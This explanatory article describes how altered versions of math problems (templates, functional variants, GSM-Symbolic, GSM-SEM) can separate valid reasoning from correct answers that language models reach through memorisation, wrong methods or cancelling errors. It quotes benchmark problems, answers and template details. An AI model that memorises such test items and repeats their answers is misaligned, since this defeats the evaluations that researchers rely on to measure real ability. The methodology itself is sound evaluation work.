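# Using altered versions of a problem to tell valid methods from lucky correct answers

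## Why one correct answer does not show a valid method

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece, from patterns in a huge body of earlier writing. Researchers measure the mathematical ability of these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. The problems range from school arithmetic to competition papers such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A scoring program extracts the final answer from the model's written solution and compares it with the known one. The benchmark score is the share of answers that match, and the rest of the solution usually has no effect on it.

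*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that comparing answers is fast, cheap and fully automatic, and *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the usual practice. Reading the solutions takes far more work. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges took four weeks to grade 5,062 proofs written by models. The judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, but when two of them graded the same proof, they still disagreed about one time in ten.

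A scoring program that checks only the final answer accepts some solutions it should reject. These are false positives, solutions that reach the correct answer through invalid reasoning. One way to catch them without hiring judges is to change the problem and ask again. The original problem is the published one, with its fixed wording and numbers, and a variant is an altered version with its own recomputed correct answer. A template, which replaces the numbers with placeholders and includes a rule for computing the answer, can generate many variants. The program still checks only the final answer, but a solver who got the original right through invalid reasoning may get the variant wrong.

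### Four ways to get 50

A car drives for 2 hours at 40 km/h and then for 2 hours at 60 km/h. What is its average speed?

Average speed is total distance divided by total time. The car covers 80 km and then 120 km, for a total of 200 km in 4 hours, so its average speed is 200/4 = 50 km/h. This method is valid for any speeds and times.

Another solver adds the two speeds and halves the sum: (40 + 60)/2 = 50. This is the right answer, but the method is wrong. A correct method weights each speed by the time the car spends at it, and the plain mean gives the same result here only because the two times are equal. The plain mean is a rival method, meaning a specific wrong procedure that gives the correct answer on the original problem.

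A third solver has seen the problem before and remembers the answer, 50. A fourth mistakenly counts each leg of the journey twice, gets 400 km in 8 hours, and divides to get 50 too.

The three faulty solvers show three ways to reach a correct answer by accident. The first is recall, which is possible when the problem and its answer were in the model's training data. The second is a wrong method that happens to give the right answer for this problem. The third is an error that does not change the answer, either because two mistakes cancel, as with the doubled distance and the doubled time, or because the mistake is in a part of the work that the answer does not depend on.

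Changing the problem affects each route differently:

- A remembered 50 stays at 50 when the numbers change, so any variant with a different correct answer exposes recall.
- The plain mean gives the right answer for any pair of speeds as long as the times stay equal, so a variant has to make the times unequal (and keep the speeds different) to expose it.
- The doubling cancels in the division whatever the numbers are, so new numbers never expose it, while a new question, such as how far the car travelled, does.

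A model's correct answer after the numbers change can therefore be very weak evidence of a valid method, depending on which numbers changed. To tell the four solvers apart, we need to test several variants and compare the whole pattern of results.

### The "Miracle Steps" study

Language models do sometimes reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model that they had trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Under this scheme, a lucky solution receives the same reward as a sound one.

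The researchers collected 680 solutions, four for each of 170 problems from AIME 2024 and three other benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first reported any errors in each solution's reasoning and explained how flawed reasoning could still have led to the right answer. It then condensed its reports into a draft list of categories. Four annotators, PhD students with substantial mathematical training, then judged for themselves whether each solution was a false positive. They gave it a category from the draft or the label "Other" with an explanation, which the researchers used to revise the list. The researchers discarded five problems, four of them because the annotators could not judge the solutions with confidence. The final taxonomy has six categories and 131 cases.

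| Category | What goes wrong | Example from the study | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | The model transforms an expression without checking that the step is allowed | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, when the solution is x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An unsound derivation lands on the right number | Striking out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | The model infers a general rule from a few cases | Finding n² + n even for n = 1, 2, 3 and declaring it even for all n | 21 |
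| Miracle Steps | Invalid or disconnected steps precede a correct expression that nothing justifies | x = 1003 appears after some confused algebra | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | The model assumes a convenient special case, which turns out to be the relevant one | Taking a triangle to be equilateral when the maximum area occurs there | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | An error does not affect what the question asks for | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

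A single solution can contain several of these flaws. In one, the model had to find all pairs of functions satisfying an equation. After two failed guesses, it wrote down the correct pair without deriving it and checked it only for n = 1. It then made an error in a later calculation, which did not affect the answer.

The six categories map onto the three routes only roughly. Miracle Steps look like recall, a point discussed further below. Outcome irrelevance is the third route, and Mang and colleagues instructed their automatic judge to put cancelling errors under the same heading. Numerical coincidences and unverified assumptions often involve a rival method in the strict sense. For example, striking out the shared digit correctly reduces 16/64 to 1/4, but it also turns 12/24 into 1/4, when the correct answer is 1/2.

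Altered problems don't always expose the faults in the other two categories, which account for 55 of the 131 cases. A solver who divides by x without checking that it is nonzero will fail on a variant where x = 0 is a solution. But n² + n is even for every n, so no variant will refute a solver who only noticed the pattern. That solver's fault is a missing proof, which altered problems can't detect because they only catch methods that give a wrong answer somewhere.

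One solution in the study reached the correct answer by coincidence, using a wrong method. The problem describes a process that reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2, then reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the problem asks where it started. The model undid the steps in the right order but counted each step as a whole application, so it undid the process twice instead of six times. Its answer was still correct because applying this process twice returns every point to where it was, and two and six are both even. Changing "six" to "nine" would not have exposed the mistake, since the model would then have undone three applications, and three and nine are both odd. Changing it to "seven" would have, because the model's method would then give (7, −1) instead of the correct answer, (7, 3).

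### Where the miraculous answers come from

If the derivation did not produce the correct answer, the model must have reached it another way. Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could reach correct answers without writing any reasoning. They had it give only a final answer, collected 64 candidates by beam search (which keeps the most probable outputs at each stage of writing), and found the correct answer among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced Miracle Steps and 63% for those with other types of false positive. By comparison, 64 different random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one 6.4% of the time.

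The researchers conclude that memorization from training probably contributes. They argue that the problems are not simply easy, because the model solves fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones on a single attempt, even when it reasons at length. They also don't think clever estimation explains the result, because the model does about equally well on OlympiadBench. Its answers include formulas and functions as well as numbers, so a model relying on estimation should do much worse there.

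This evidence suggests memorization but doesn't prove it. A model could have the right answer somewhere among 64 candidates without remembering it. For one AIME problem whose answer is 540, the candidates included 480, 600, 840, 900, 960 and 1,080, which looks at least as much like informed estimation as recall. The rate for other false positives was also high, at 63%. If the comparison used the cases in the taxonomy, the 83% is based on at most 21 problems. Mang and colleagues call the link to memorization correlational. Variants test for memorization more directly, because a memorized answer to the original problem is wrong for any variant with a different answer.

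### Larger models on 32 selected questions

The same study tested four of the leading models of September 2025 on 32 questions, with one response per question, and human annotators read every response. The false positive rates were 4 of 29 for GPT-5 (13.8%), 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (29.6%), 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet (42.3%) and 12 of 25 for o4-mini (48%). The denominators are presumably the numbers of questions each model answered correctly.

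The researchers selected questions on which bad reasoning leads to the right answer, so these are not general rates. They included a question only if the small baseline model had answered it correctly at least once in 32 attempts and all of its correct answers were false positives. The o4-mini figure is also less reliable because the model's solutions were so terse that the annotators sometimes had trouble assessing them. Some of its "false positives" may be sound arguments with steps left out.

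What the set does show is that larger models fall for some of the same questions. One of them asks how many pairs of positive real numbers (a, b) satisfy

(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab.

The left side is never smaller than 32ab for positive a and b, and it equals 32ab only at a = 1/2, b = 1, so the answer is one. Claude 4 Sonnet found this pair by trial and error, reported that some other values did not work, and answered that there was only one pair. This alternative method gives the correct answer here but fails when the problem changes slightly. If 33 replaces 32, infinitely many pairs satisfy the equation, but a solver who stops at the first success would still answer "one".

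### False positives on ordinary problem sets

For less selective figures, the annotations of the small model are a start. When Mang and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human readers, the humans rejected the reasoning in 152 of the model's 403 correct solutions, or 38%. (The paper does not reconcile this count with the 131 cases in the taxonomy.)

Stronger models vary widely in how often their correct answers come with valid proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues took competition problems from 2025, kept only solutions with a correct final answer, and had their judges grade the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but when a valid proof was also required, accuracy fell by about 8% for Gemini and almost 30% for o3. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof.

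The difficulty and form of a question also matter. Wang and colleagues found that the false positive rate of Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a specialized model from 2024, rose as the benchmarks got harder. They did not test models that reason at length before answering, so the finding may not apply to current systems. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures*, a 2025 paper that tested older models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, counted 21 correct answers with erroneous solutions, about 5% of the total. Some questions in that test began "Is it possible to…", and a model can correctly answer "No" to such a question for a bad reason.

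All these figures probably overstate accidental correctness, because graders also fail solutions that use a workable method but leave a gap in the argument. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports results for individual steps in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, run without its extended reasoning mode. In solutions with correct answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, while in solutions with incorrect answers, 49.9% of the steps were right.

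In the most recent comparison, which covers newer models, Petrov and colleagues sampled 200 solutions to competition problems and asked GPT-5.4 to judge each one as a full proof. Checking only the final answer agreed with GPT-5.4's judgment 73.0% of the time. Adding a second automatic check, on whether each step followed from something already established, raised agreement to 91.5%.

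## Writing a template that generates variants

It is easy to write one variant by hand by changing two numbers and working out the new answer, but a test with fifty variants of each of a hundred problems needs a program that produces a sensible question and a correct answer every time. The template writer decides which parts may vary, sets a range for each, writes the conditions that keep the problem sensible, turns the answer into a formula or program, generates the variants and checks them. Errors come more often from a missing condition, or from wording that no longer fits the numbers, than from the arithmetic.

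### Three functions for each problem

Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, built templates by hand for MATH, a benchmark with 5,000 competition-style test problems in subjects from prealgebra to precalculus. They rewrote each problem as three functions, which are short pieces of code:

- `inputs` draws random values.
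- `problem` puts those values into the wording of the question.
- `solution` computes the correct answer from the same values.

They call the result a functional variant of the original. A sound derivation of the original answer should work for every variant, with only the values changing.

A seed is a number that determines all the random values, so the same seed always produces the same problem. Srivastava and colleagues derived each seed from the name of a month, such as "Dec-2023", and the text of the original problem. Running every template with one month's seeds produces a set of new problems called a snapshot. Snapshots have the same format as MATH, so existing scoring programs can use them unchanged. When the paper came out, the team had converted 2,060 of the 5,000 problems, including every problem that the models they tested had solved in its original form.

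### The SIXTEEN template

One of the original problems is, roughly, to find the probability that the two E's are not next to each other after the letters of the word SIXTEEN are shuffled at random.

The published solution counts arrangements. There are 7! ways to order seven letters, but swapping the two E's changes nothing, so there are 7!/2 = 2,520 distinct arrangements. To count the ones with the E's together, the solution treats EE as a single block, which leaves six objects with 6! = 720 orderings. The E's are therefore together with probability 720/2,520 = 2/7 and apart with probability 5/7.

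The same steps work for any word of L letters with exactly two E's:

P(together) = (L − 1)! / (L!/2) = 2/L

P(apart) = 1 − 2/L = (L − 2)/L

The template varies the word but keeps its two E's, because the question mentions them, and fills in the rest with random letters. L ranges from 6 to 16. The word must contain exactly two E's, so the `inputs` function draws the other letters from an alphabet without E. The `solution` function subtracts 2 from the length, divides by the length and cancels common factors, so a 14-letter word gives 6/7 rather than 12/14. One seed might produce the word KEEWPTAXM, which has nine letters and the answer 7/9.

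The other letters can repeat, and in a 16-letter word they almost always do, but the probability that the two E's are adjacent is still 2/L. The E's are equally likely to land on any of the L(L − 1)/2 pairs of positions, and L − 1 of those pairs are adjacent. In the original method, L!/2 is no longer the number of distinct arrangements when other letters repeat, but the repeated letters divide both counts by the same factor, which cancels. A careful solver has to notice this, so some variants are slightly harder than the original.

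The range is also flawed because it includes L = 7, the length of SIXTEEN, which gives the original answer of 5/7. If the generator picks all eleven lengths equally often, a solver who only remembers that answer will pass one variant in eleven. Leaving out 7 would fix this, but a solver who computes the share of letters that are not E would still pass at every length, because that share is also (L − 2)/L.

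### How a template goes wrong

The other template that Srivastava and colleagues print in full is for a problem about two spinners. Spinner I has four equal sections labeled 2, 3, 4 and 5, and Spinner II has five labeled 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The solver has to find the probability that the product of one spin of each is a two-digit even number. Seven of the 20 equally likely pairs qualify, so the answer is 7/20.

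The code avoids two errors. Its `solution` function counts a product only if the number from Spinner I is even. That is correct only when every label on Spinner II is odd, so `inputs` gives Spinner II odd labels. The code also takes one label on each spinner from the upper half of its range so that at least one product qualifies. Otherwise, some variants would have a probability of zero.

A third error is that the wording always describes Spinner I as having "four equal sections", but the code adds up to five extra labels to it. If each number of extras from zero to five is equally likely, five variants in six describe a four-section spinner with more than four labels. GPT-4 solved the original but replied "NO SOLUTION" to all three snapshots, as its instructions told it to do when it could not answer a problem. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that its success on the original had been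 spurious. They may be right, but "no solution" is a fair reply to most of the problems this code generates.

The spinner template also makes the arithmetic harder. It picks the number of digits in the target product from 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. At ten digits, most of the labels are five-digit numbers, and the solver may have to consider up to 45 products. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their generator occasionally produces numbers too large for a model to handle even when its reasoning is right. In this template, ten-digit targets should come up about one time in five. A model that fails such a variant may have used a valid method but made a multiplication error.

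Two other MATH problems in the paper show how the obvious template can go wrong. One asks for the area between two concentric circles with radii 1 and 10, which is 99π. The general formula is π(R² − r²), where R is the outer radius and r is the inner one. If the generator draws the two radii independently, r will sometimes equal R, leaving no region to measure, or exceed it, giving a negative area. Requiring r < R prevents both errors.

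The other problem is more likely to mislead a template author, because the obvious formula is wrong. It asks for the smallest positive n at which p(n) and p(n + 1) have a common factor greater than 1, where p(n) = n² − n + 41. The answer is 41, which suggests a template with c in place of 41 and "the answer is c" as its formula. If c is odd, both values are odd and differ by 2n, so any common factor must divide n and therefore c. The smallest such n is the smallest prime factor of c. For a prime like 41 that is c itself, but for c = 15 it is 3, since p(3) = 21 and p(4) = 27. If c is even, both values are always even, so the answer is 1. The author must either restrict c to odd primes or write a better formula.

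Writing the answer as a program can also reveal errors in the benchmark. For the equation √(3x + 6) = x + 2, the answer key that Srivastava and colleagues quote lists only x = 1, but x = −2 is also a solution.

Some problems can't be varied, either because they are already in symbols or because only one version makes sense. Srivastava and colleagues left these unchanged in every snapshot. Of the 541 problems that GPT-4 solved in the original form and in all three snapshots, 239 were of this kind, so it had answered the same question four times. Anyone who reports results from templates should count such problems separately.

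### The checks behind GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used simpler problems in *GSM-Symbolic*. They wrote templates for 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems that need only the four basic operations. They generated 50 variants from each template, or 5,000 in all. The templates vary names, foods and currencies as well as numbers.

These templates often require one number to be divisible by another so that the answer is a whole number. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sells altogether. A template for it must keep the April number even so that the May number is whole.

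Conditions like this rule out many combinations of values, so the researchers had to widen some ranges to get enough variants. As a result, GSM-Symbolic has more three-digit answers than GSM8K and fewer one- and two-digit ones. To check whether this affected accuracy, they gave two models of the time, Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium, plain arithmetic questions such as "What is x plus y?", with at least 1,000 cases for each operation and digit length. Both models were nearly perfect at addition and subtraction up to four digits and very accurate at multiplication and division. For these two models, at least, the larger numbers alone should not reduce accuracy much.

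The researchers then checked the templates in four ways:

- The original values had to satisfy all the conditions, and the answer formula had to turn them into the original answer.
- None of the original values could remain in the template's text, where a leftover number would contradict the new ones.
- A person read 10 random variants from each template, a fifth of the whole set.
- After testing all the models, the researchers reread any question that fewer than two of them had answered correctly.

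Comparing the formula's result with the original answer is the easiest of these checks, but it tests the formula on only one set of values. The faulty formula "the answer is c" would pass, because c and the correct answer are both 41 in the original problem. A template can get the original right by accident, just as a model can, and in both cases the remedy is to compare its answers with independent solutions to a few variants.

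The check on model success catches a faulty question only if the fault makes models disagree with the key, which often doesn't happen. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) points to a GSM-Symbolic question in which Andre catches 6 cods. The text gives only three of the weights, for the first, second and last fish, then asks how much he earns from selling them all. In another variant Faisal catches 4 cods, again with three weights. The template evidently varies the number of fish but not the list of weights. A model that adds the three weights and multiplies by the price probably matches the key, so the check would not have flagged the question. The hand-reading also missed the fault.

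Models' replies can also help identify variants that may be faulty. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, a 2026 re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic, reproduces solutions by two small older models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, that end by stating that the question contains an error. The models may well be mistaken, but such replies take almost no effort to collect, and the paper also shows wording that a reader would want to fix, such as a customer who "gets 1 hours free".

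### Handing the work to a language model

Converting problems by hand is slow. Seven people did most of the coding for the functional version of MATH. Two projects from 2026 use language models for most of this work, and they differ in what they change.

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, change only the numbers. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, extracts the structure of a problem, and ordinary code checks each step. For the problem about Natalia's clips, the pipeline runs as follows:

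1. The model writes the calculation as an expression, april + april/divisor, with april = 48 and divisor = 2. The code confirms that this gives the original answer, 72.
2. The model lists which quantities may change and what rules they must obey, such as being a positive whole number.
3. The model proposes new values, 30 and 5. The code checks them against the rules and computes the new answer, 30 + 30/5 = 36.
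4. The model lists the exact phrases to replace, and the code replaces them without touching the rest of the text. "Half as many" becomes "a fifth as many".
5. A final audit compares the finished question with the new values and answer, and drops anything doubtful.

In the fourth step, simply inserting the new number could produce "she sold 5 clips in May", which is a different problem. A quantity can also appear twice. One problem about chairs contains "a capacity of two people each" and later "the rest each had two people". If the pipeline changes only the first mention, the question contradicts itself.

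Singh and colleagues change the story but keep the numbers and the answer, so they don't need to recompute the answer. Their pipeline, GSM-SEM, uses two prompts. With one, they give a language model the worked solution and ask it for a new question that fits. With the other, they give it the original question and ask for different facts around the same numbers, so that a plague infecting people might become a rumor spreading. Code then compares the numbers in the old and new questions, GPT-4o checks whether the stored answer still looks correct, and a similarity filter removes near-duplicates. People then read every remaining question.

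Every valid GSM-SEM variant has the same answer as the original problem, so a model that recognizes the original and repeats the answer it remembers will always be right. The method can show whether a new story confuses a model, but it can't detect this kind of recall.

The two pipelines discard very different shares of their material. MAWPS and MultiArith, in the table, contain shorter and more regular word problems than GSM8K does.

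| Pipeline | Source problems | Candidates | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric remapping | GSM8K | 1,885 | 732 | 61.2% |
| Numeric remapping | MAWPS | 1,700 | 1,597 | 6.1% |
| Numeric remapping | MultiArith | 593 | 570 | 3.9% |
| GSM-SEM | GSM8K | 1,000 | 685 | 31.5% |

For numeric remapping, the candidates are the problems that GPT-OSS-120B had solved in their original form. Three-fifths of those from GSM8K dropped out, and the rest are an unusual selection because problems with long or varied wording are probably the most likely to drop out. The GSM-SEM figure includes both bad and redundant questions, since automatic validation removed 20% of the 1,000 generated questions and the similarity filter removed 10% of the remainder.

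We don't know how many of the questions kept in numeric remapping are still faulty, because Barker and colleagues relied mainly on automatic checks and did not read the whole set. As a rough guide, human readers in GSM-SEM rejected 3.9% of the questions that had passed every automatic filter, according to the paper's appendix (the main text puts the figure below 3%). GPT-OSS-120B gave wrong answers to 89 of the 732 GSM8K variants made by numeric remapping. If 3% of those variants were faulty, the 22 faulty questions could account for about a quarter of its errors.

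Automatic checks also miss faults in the original problem. In one MAWPS problem, Mrs. Hilt's desk is 30 feet from the water fountain, and the question is how far she walks on her trips to the fountain. The answer key counts each trip one way and gives 120 feet. For a variant with a distance of 25 feet and five trips, the pipeline also counts one way and gives 125 feet. A solver who includes the walk back gets 250 feet, which is at least as sensible. The variant still passes every check because the formula agrees with the original answer key.

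Singh and colleagues found a stranger case while filtering. In the original problem, someone pours 15 liters of peach drink, four-sixths of it water, into 20 liters of grape drink that is two-fifths water, and spills 6 liters of the peach drink on the way. The remaining drink contains 14 liters of water. In the generated version, the peach drink is 60% water and the spill happens after the mixing, yet the stored answer is still 14. The correct answer is 13.4 liters if only peach drink spills, and about 14.1 if the mixture spills. Llama 4 Maverick also answered 14, using the original fraction in its solution. This makes it unreliable to treat a model's success as a sign of a sound question, because a model that recalls the old answer will confirm a faulty key.

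GSM-SEM also has an optional difficulty filter, which removes some or all of the variants that three held-out models all answered correctly. At the medium setting, 300 of the 685 questions remain, and at the strictest, only 111. Models often fail faulty questions, so a filter like this tends to keep them. This makes the human reading even more important for these smaller sets.

### Publishing the problems but not the generator

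Srivastava and colleagues decided never to release their template code. Instead, they promised three new snapshots every quarter, starting with October, November and December 2023. They were worried about contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data. A published snapshot can end up in training data like any other test, but the next seed produces problems that no model has seen.

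Releasing the generator would weaken this protection, because anyone could run it to produce unlimited practice on exactly the kinds of problem in the test. This takes little effort. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 10,000 training problems from just 50 templates when they wanted to see whether practice helped a small model. (It helped slightly on new problems of the same difficulty and made the model worse on harder ones, but they had kept those 50 templates separate from the ones in the test.)

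But if templates are kept secret, outsiders can't correct or extend them. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates, so *LPDS* (2026) could reuse them for a new study, adding names and objects by hand while keeping the original number ranges. Someone who sees only a snapshot of the generated problems might still notice a four-section spinner with seven labels, but they couldn't find an answer formula that fails only for values that haven't come up yet.

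## Choosing numbers on which wrong methods give different answers

A variant can expose a wrong method only if that method gives a wrong answer on it, and random values leave this to chance. More reliably, the test writer can list the wrong methods that a model might use on the original problem, write each one as a formula, and look for values on which each formula gives a different wrong answer. If a model then gives one of these predicted answers, that is much stronger evidence about which method it used than an unpredicted wrong answer would be.

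Take the car that drives for 2 hours at 40 km/h and 2 hours at 60 km/h. Recall gives 50, and so does the plain mean of the speeds. A third rival weights each speed by the time spent at the other one, which makes no difference when the times are equal. Here are all the methods on the original and on two possible variants:

| Method | Original: 40 and 60 km/h, 2 h each | Variant A: 40 km/h for 1 h, 60 km/h for 3 h | Variant B: 60 km/h for 1 h, 90 km/h for 2 h |
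|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance over total time (valid) | 50 | 55 | 80 |
| Plain mean of the speeds | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Each speed weighted by the other's time | 50 | 45 | 70 |
| Recall of the old answer | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Only the valid method gives 55 on variant A, but a model could reach 50 either by averaging the speeds or by repeating a memorized answer to the original problem, and we couldn't tell which. On variant B, every method gives a different answer. A short program can find such values by computing every formula for each candidate set and discarding the set if any two results match.

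### Cancelling the 6 in 16/64

Striking out the shared digit in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct. To see how often this works, call the digits of the numerator a and b, and those of the denominator b and c. The fraction is (10a + b)/(10b + c), and the trick gives a/c. Cross-multiplying shows that the two are equal exactly when

10ab = c(9a + b).

With digits from 1 to 9 there are 729 such fractions, and the trick is right for 13 of them. Nine of those are trivial cases like 33/33, where all the digits are the same. The other four are 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

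One random variant fails to expose the trick 13 times in 729, or 1.8% of the time. Two independent variants both fail about 0.03% of the time. A writer who picks values by hand should still run the check, because 26/65 looks like a good variant but does not expose the trick.

### Adding instead of multiplying

If a problem asks how many tiles are in 2 rows of 2, adding the numbers gives the correct answer, 4, just as multiplying them does. The two methods agree only when x + y = xy, which can be rewritten as (x − 1)(y − 1) = 1. Among whole numbers from 2 upwards, the only solution is x = y = 2. Adding therefore gives the right answer for only one of the 361 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 2 to 20, or 0.28%.

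Counting the coincidences exactly was possible in both of these cases, but it may be impractical for longer formulas and is impossible for a rival that isn't on the list. The Schwartz-Zippel lemma gives an upper limit on the number of coincidences that holds even when the rival is unknown.

The lemma applies to polynomials, which are formulas built from variables and constants using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A polynomial's degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats, so xy and x² both have degree 2. The lemma covers two different polynomials of degree at most d, with each variable's value drawn independently and uniformly from a finite set S with |S| members. The chance that the two polynomials give the same result is at most d/|S|. Over k independent draws of all the variables, the chance that they agree every time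 is at most (d/|S|)^k.

*New Techniques for Constructing Rare-Case Hard Functions* (2024) also concludes from the lemma that two different polynomials of low degree can't agree too often. The lemma is usually stated as a limit on how often a single nonzero polynomial can equal zero. It applies to two formulas because subtracting a rival from the valid formula gives a polynomial that is zero wherever they agree.

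This works because a polynomial in one variable has no more zeros than its degree, unless it is zero everywhere. In the tile example, fixing x turns x + y = xy into a linear equation in y, which has at most one solution. The proof extends the bound to more variables by treating them one at a time.

In *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, Lipton (2009) recalls that he and Richard DeMillo published a version of it in 1978 because they were working on program testing. He notes that a test that uses no randomness may need as many as (d + 1)^n evaluations for a polynomial in n variables. In the car problem, with two speeds and two times, that could mean 81 variants, whereas a few random ones make a coincidence very unlikely.

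### How close the limit comes to the real figure

For the tiles, d = 2 and |S| = 19, so the lemma limits agreement to at most 2/19 of the pairs, or 10.5%. *Algorithmizing the Multiplicity Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (2021) states the limit as a count of points on a grid, which here is 38 of the 361 pairs. This rival agrees on only 1 pair, far below the limit.

It isn't always. In the car problem, write v₁ and v₂ for the speeds and t₁ and t₂ for the times. The correct average minus the plain mean is

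(v₁ − v₂)(t₁ − t₂) / (2(t₁ + t₂)),

which is zero whenever the speeds are equal or the times are equal. If all four quantities come independently from the same 19 values, this happens in 10.2% of draws, almost the maximum.

| Valid formula and rival | Values | Limit from the lemma | Real rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10a + b)/(10b + c) and a/c | Digits 1 to 9 | 22.2% | 1.8% |
| xy and x + y | 2 to 20 | 10.5% | 0.28% |
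| Average speed and plain mean | 19 values for each quantity | 10.5% | 10.2% |

(Two of these comparisons involve division. The lemma applies to them after cross-multiplying, and the degree is the degree of the result.)

A test writer can use the limit to decide how many variants are enough. With 19 values and degree 2, the chance that a given rival passes every variant is at most 0.12% for three variants and 0.012% for four. Widening the range to 200 values for each variable lowers the limit to 0.01% with only two variants, although larger numbers make the arithmetic harder.

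The chance that at least one of several rivals matches the correct answer on every variant is no more than the sum of their separate chances. For ten rivals of degree 2 and four variants with 19 values, that chance is at most 0.12%. *Simple generators of rational function fields* (2026) gets a similar limit for several polynomials by multiplying them together, since the product is zero whenever any one of them is.

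The same reasoning applies when two wrong formulas give the same answer as each other. Four wrong formulas and the valid one make ten pairs, so if the formulas have degree 2 and each variable can take 1,000 values, a random variant has at least a 98% chance of giving five different answers.

These figures assume that the solver uses the same formula on every variant. Choosing values by checking them against the list of wrong methods doesn't rely on chance, and a single variant can distinguish the valid method from every wrong one on the list. Random draws are still worth adding because the list may be incomplete.

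### Where the limit does not apply

The first thing that can break it is a condition on the values. The lemma needs independent draws, but templates often tie their values together so that the answer comes out neatly. Suppose the writer of the fraction template wants every answer to be 1 over a whole number greater than 1. Only nine of the 729 fractions qualify:

12/24, 13/39, 14/42, 16/64, 19/95, 24/48, 28/84, 37/74 and 49/98.

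Cancelling the shared digit gives the right answer for three of them: 16/64, 19/95 and 49/98. A harmless-looking preference for tidy answers has raised the chance of failing to detect the trick from 1.8% to 33%, above the lemma's 22.2% limit for independent digits. Even if the writer removes the original fraction, cancelling still gives the right answer for two of the remaining eight.

The lemma also doesn't cover the many methods that aren't polynomials, such as rounding, taking the larger of two numbers, finding a common factor or looking at digits. When an odd constant c replaces 41 in the problem about p(n) = n² − n + 41, the correct answer is the smallest prime factor of c, while the tempting rule gives c itself. The two agree whenever c is an odd prime, as are 24 of the 49 odd numbers from 3 to 99, so the wrong rule would pass four random variants 5.8% of the time. If the correct answer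 had been some other polynomial of degree 1, the two would have agreed on at most one of the 49 values.

The most serious failure occurs when the rival method and the valid one agree on every variant the template can produce. The lemma doesn't help because it applies only to formulas that differ, and on this template the two methods are the same formula.

### A rival that passes every SIXTEEN variant

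In every word of L letters from the SIXTEEN template, for example, the share of letters that are not E equals the probability that the two E's are not adjacent, (L − 2)/L. More words from the template therefore can't expose a solver who computes that share without considering arrangements or adjacency.

Srivastava and colleagues call the likelihood that a model solves the original and three snapshots by accident "miniscule". In support, they report that their measured gap in accuracy hardly changes after the third snapshot. But the gap would also level off if some of the surviving solutions used wrong methods that always give the same answer as the valid one, since further snapshots would never remove them. They mention that some templates might be simple enough for a model to pass by matching a pattern, but expect such cases to be rare.

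GPT-4 doesn't seem to have used the rival method on this template, because it solved the original but only one of the three snapshots. A solver who consistently counted the letters that are not E would have solved all of them, so the example still shows a gap in the argument.

A variant tests a method only on the features it changes. Variants made from the SIXTEEN template differ in word length and in the letters other than E, but they all have two E's and involve adjacency in a row. To separate the two methods, the writer has to change either the number of E's or the condition about adjacency in a row.

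Suppose a seven-letter word has three E's, and the question is how likely it is that no two of them are adjacent. There are 35 ways to choose three positions out of seven, and 10 of them have no two adjacent, so the answer is 10/35 = 2/7. A wrong method that takes the share of letters that are not E would give 4/7 instead.

Seven letters is still a poor choice, though. A solver who remembers the formula (L − 2)/L gets 5/7, and so does one who remembers only the answer to the original problem. With eight letters, these separate as well:

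| Method | Three E's in eight letters |
|---|---|
| Choosing positions with no two adjacent (valid) | 5/14 |
| Share of letters that are not E | 5/8 |
| Formula remembered from the two-E problem | 3/4 |
| Recall of the original answer | 5/7 |
| Treating all three E's as one block | 25/28 |

The last row shows the result of using the published solution's method without adapting it. That method excludes only the arrangements where all three E's are together and keeps those where just two are adjacent.

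This variant is harder than the original, so a model could fail it despite having used a valid method on SIXTEEN. Failure alone would therefore be weak evidence about how the model solved SIXTEEN. An answer of 5/8 would suggest that the model used the share of letters, and 25/28 would suggest that it attempted the original method.

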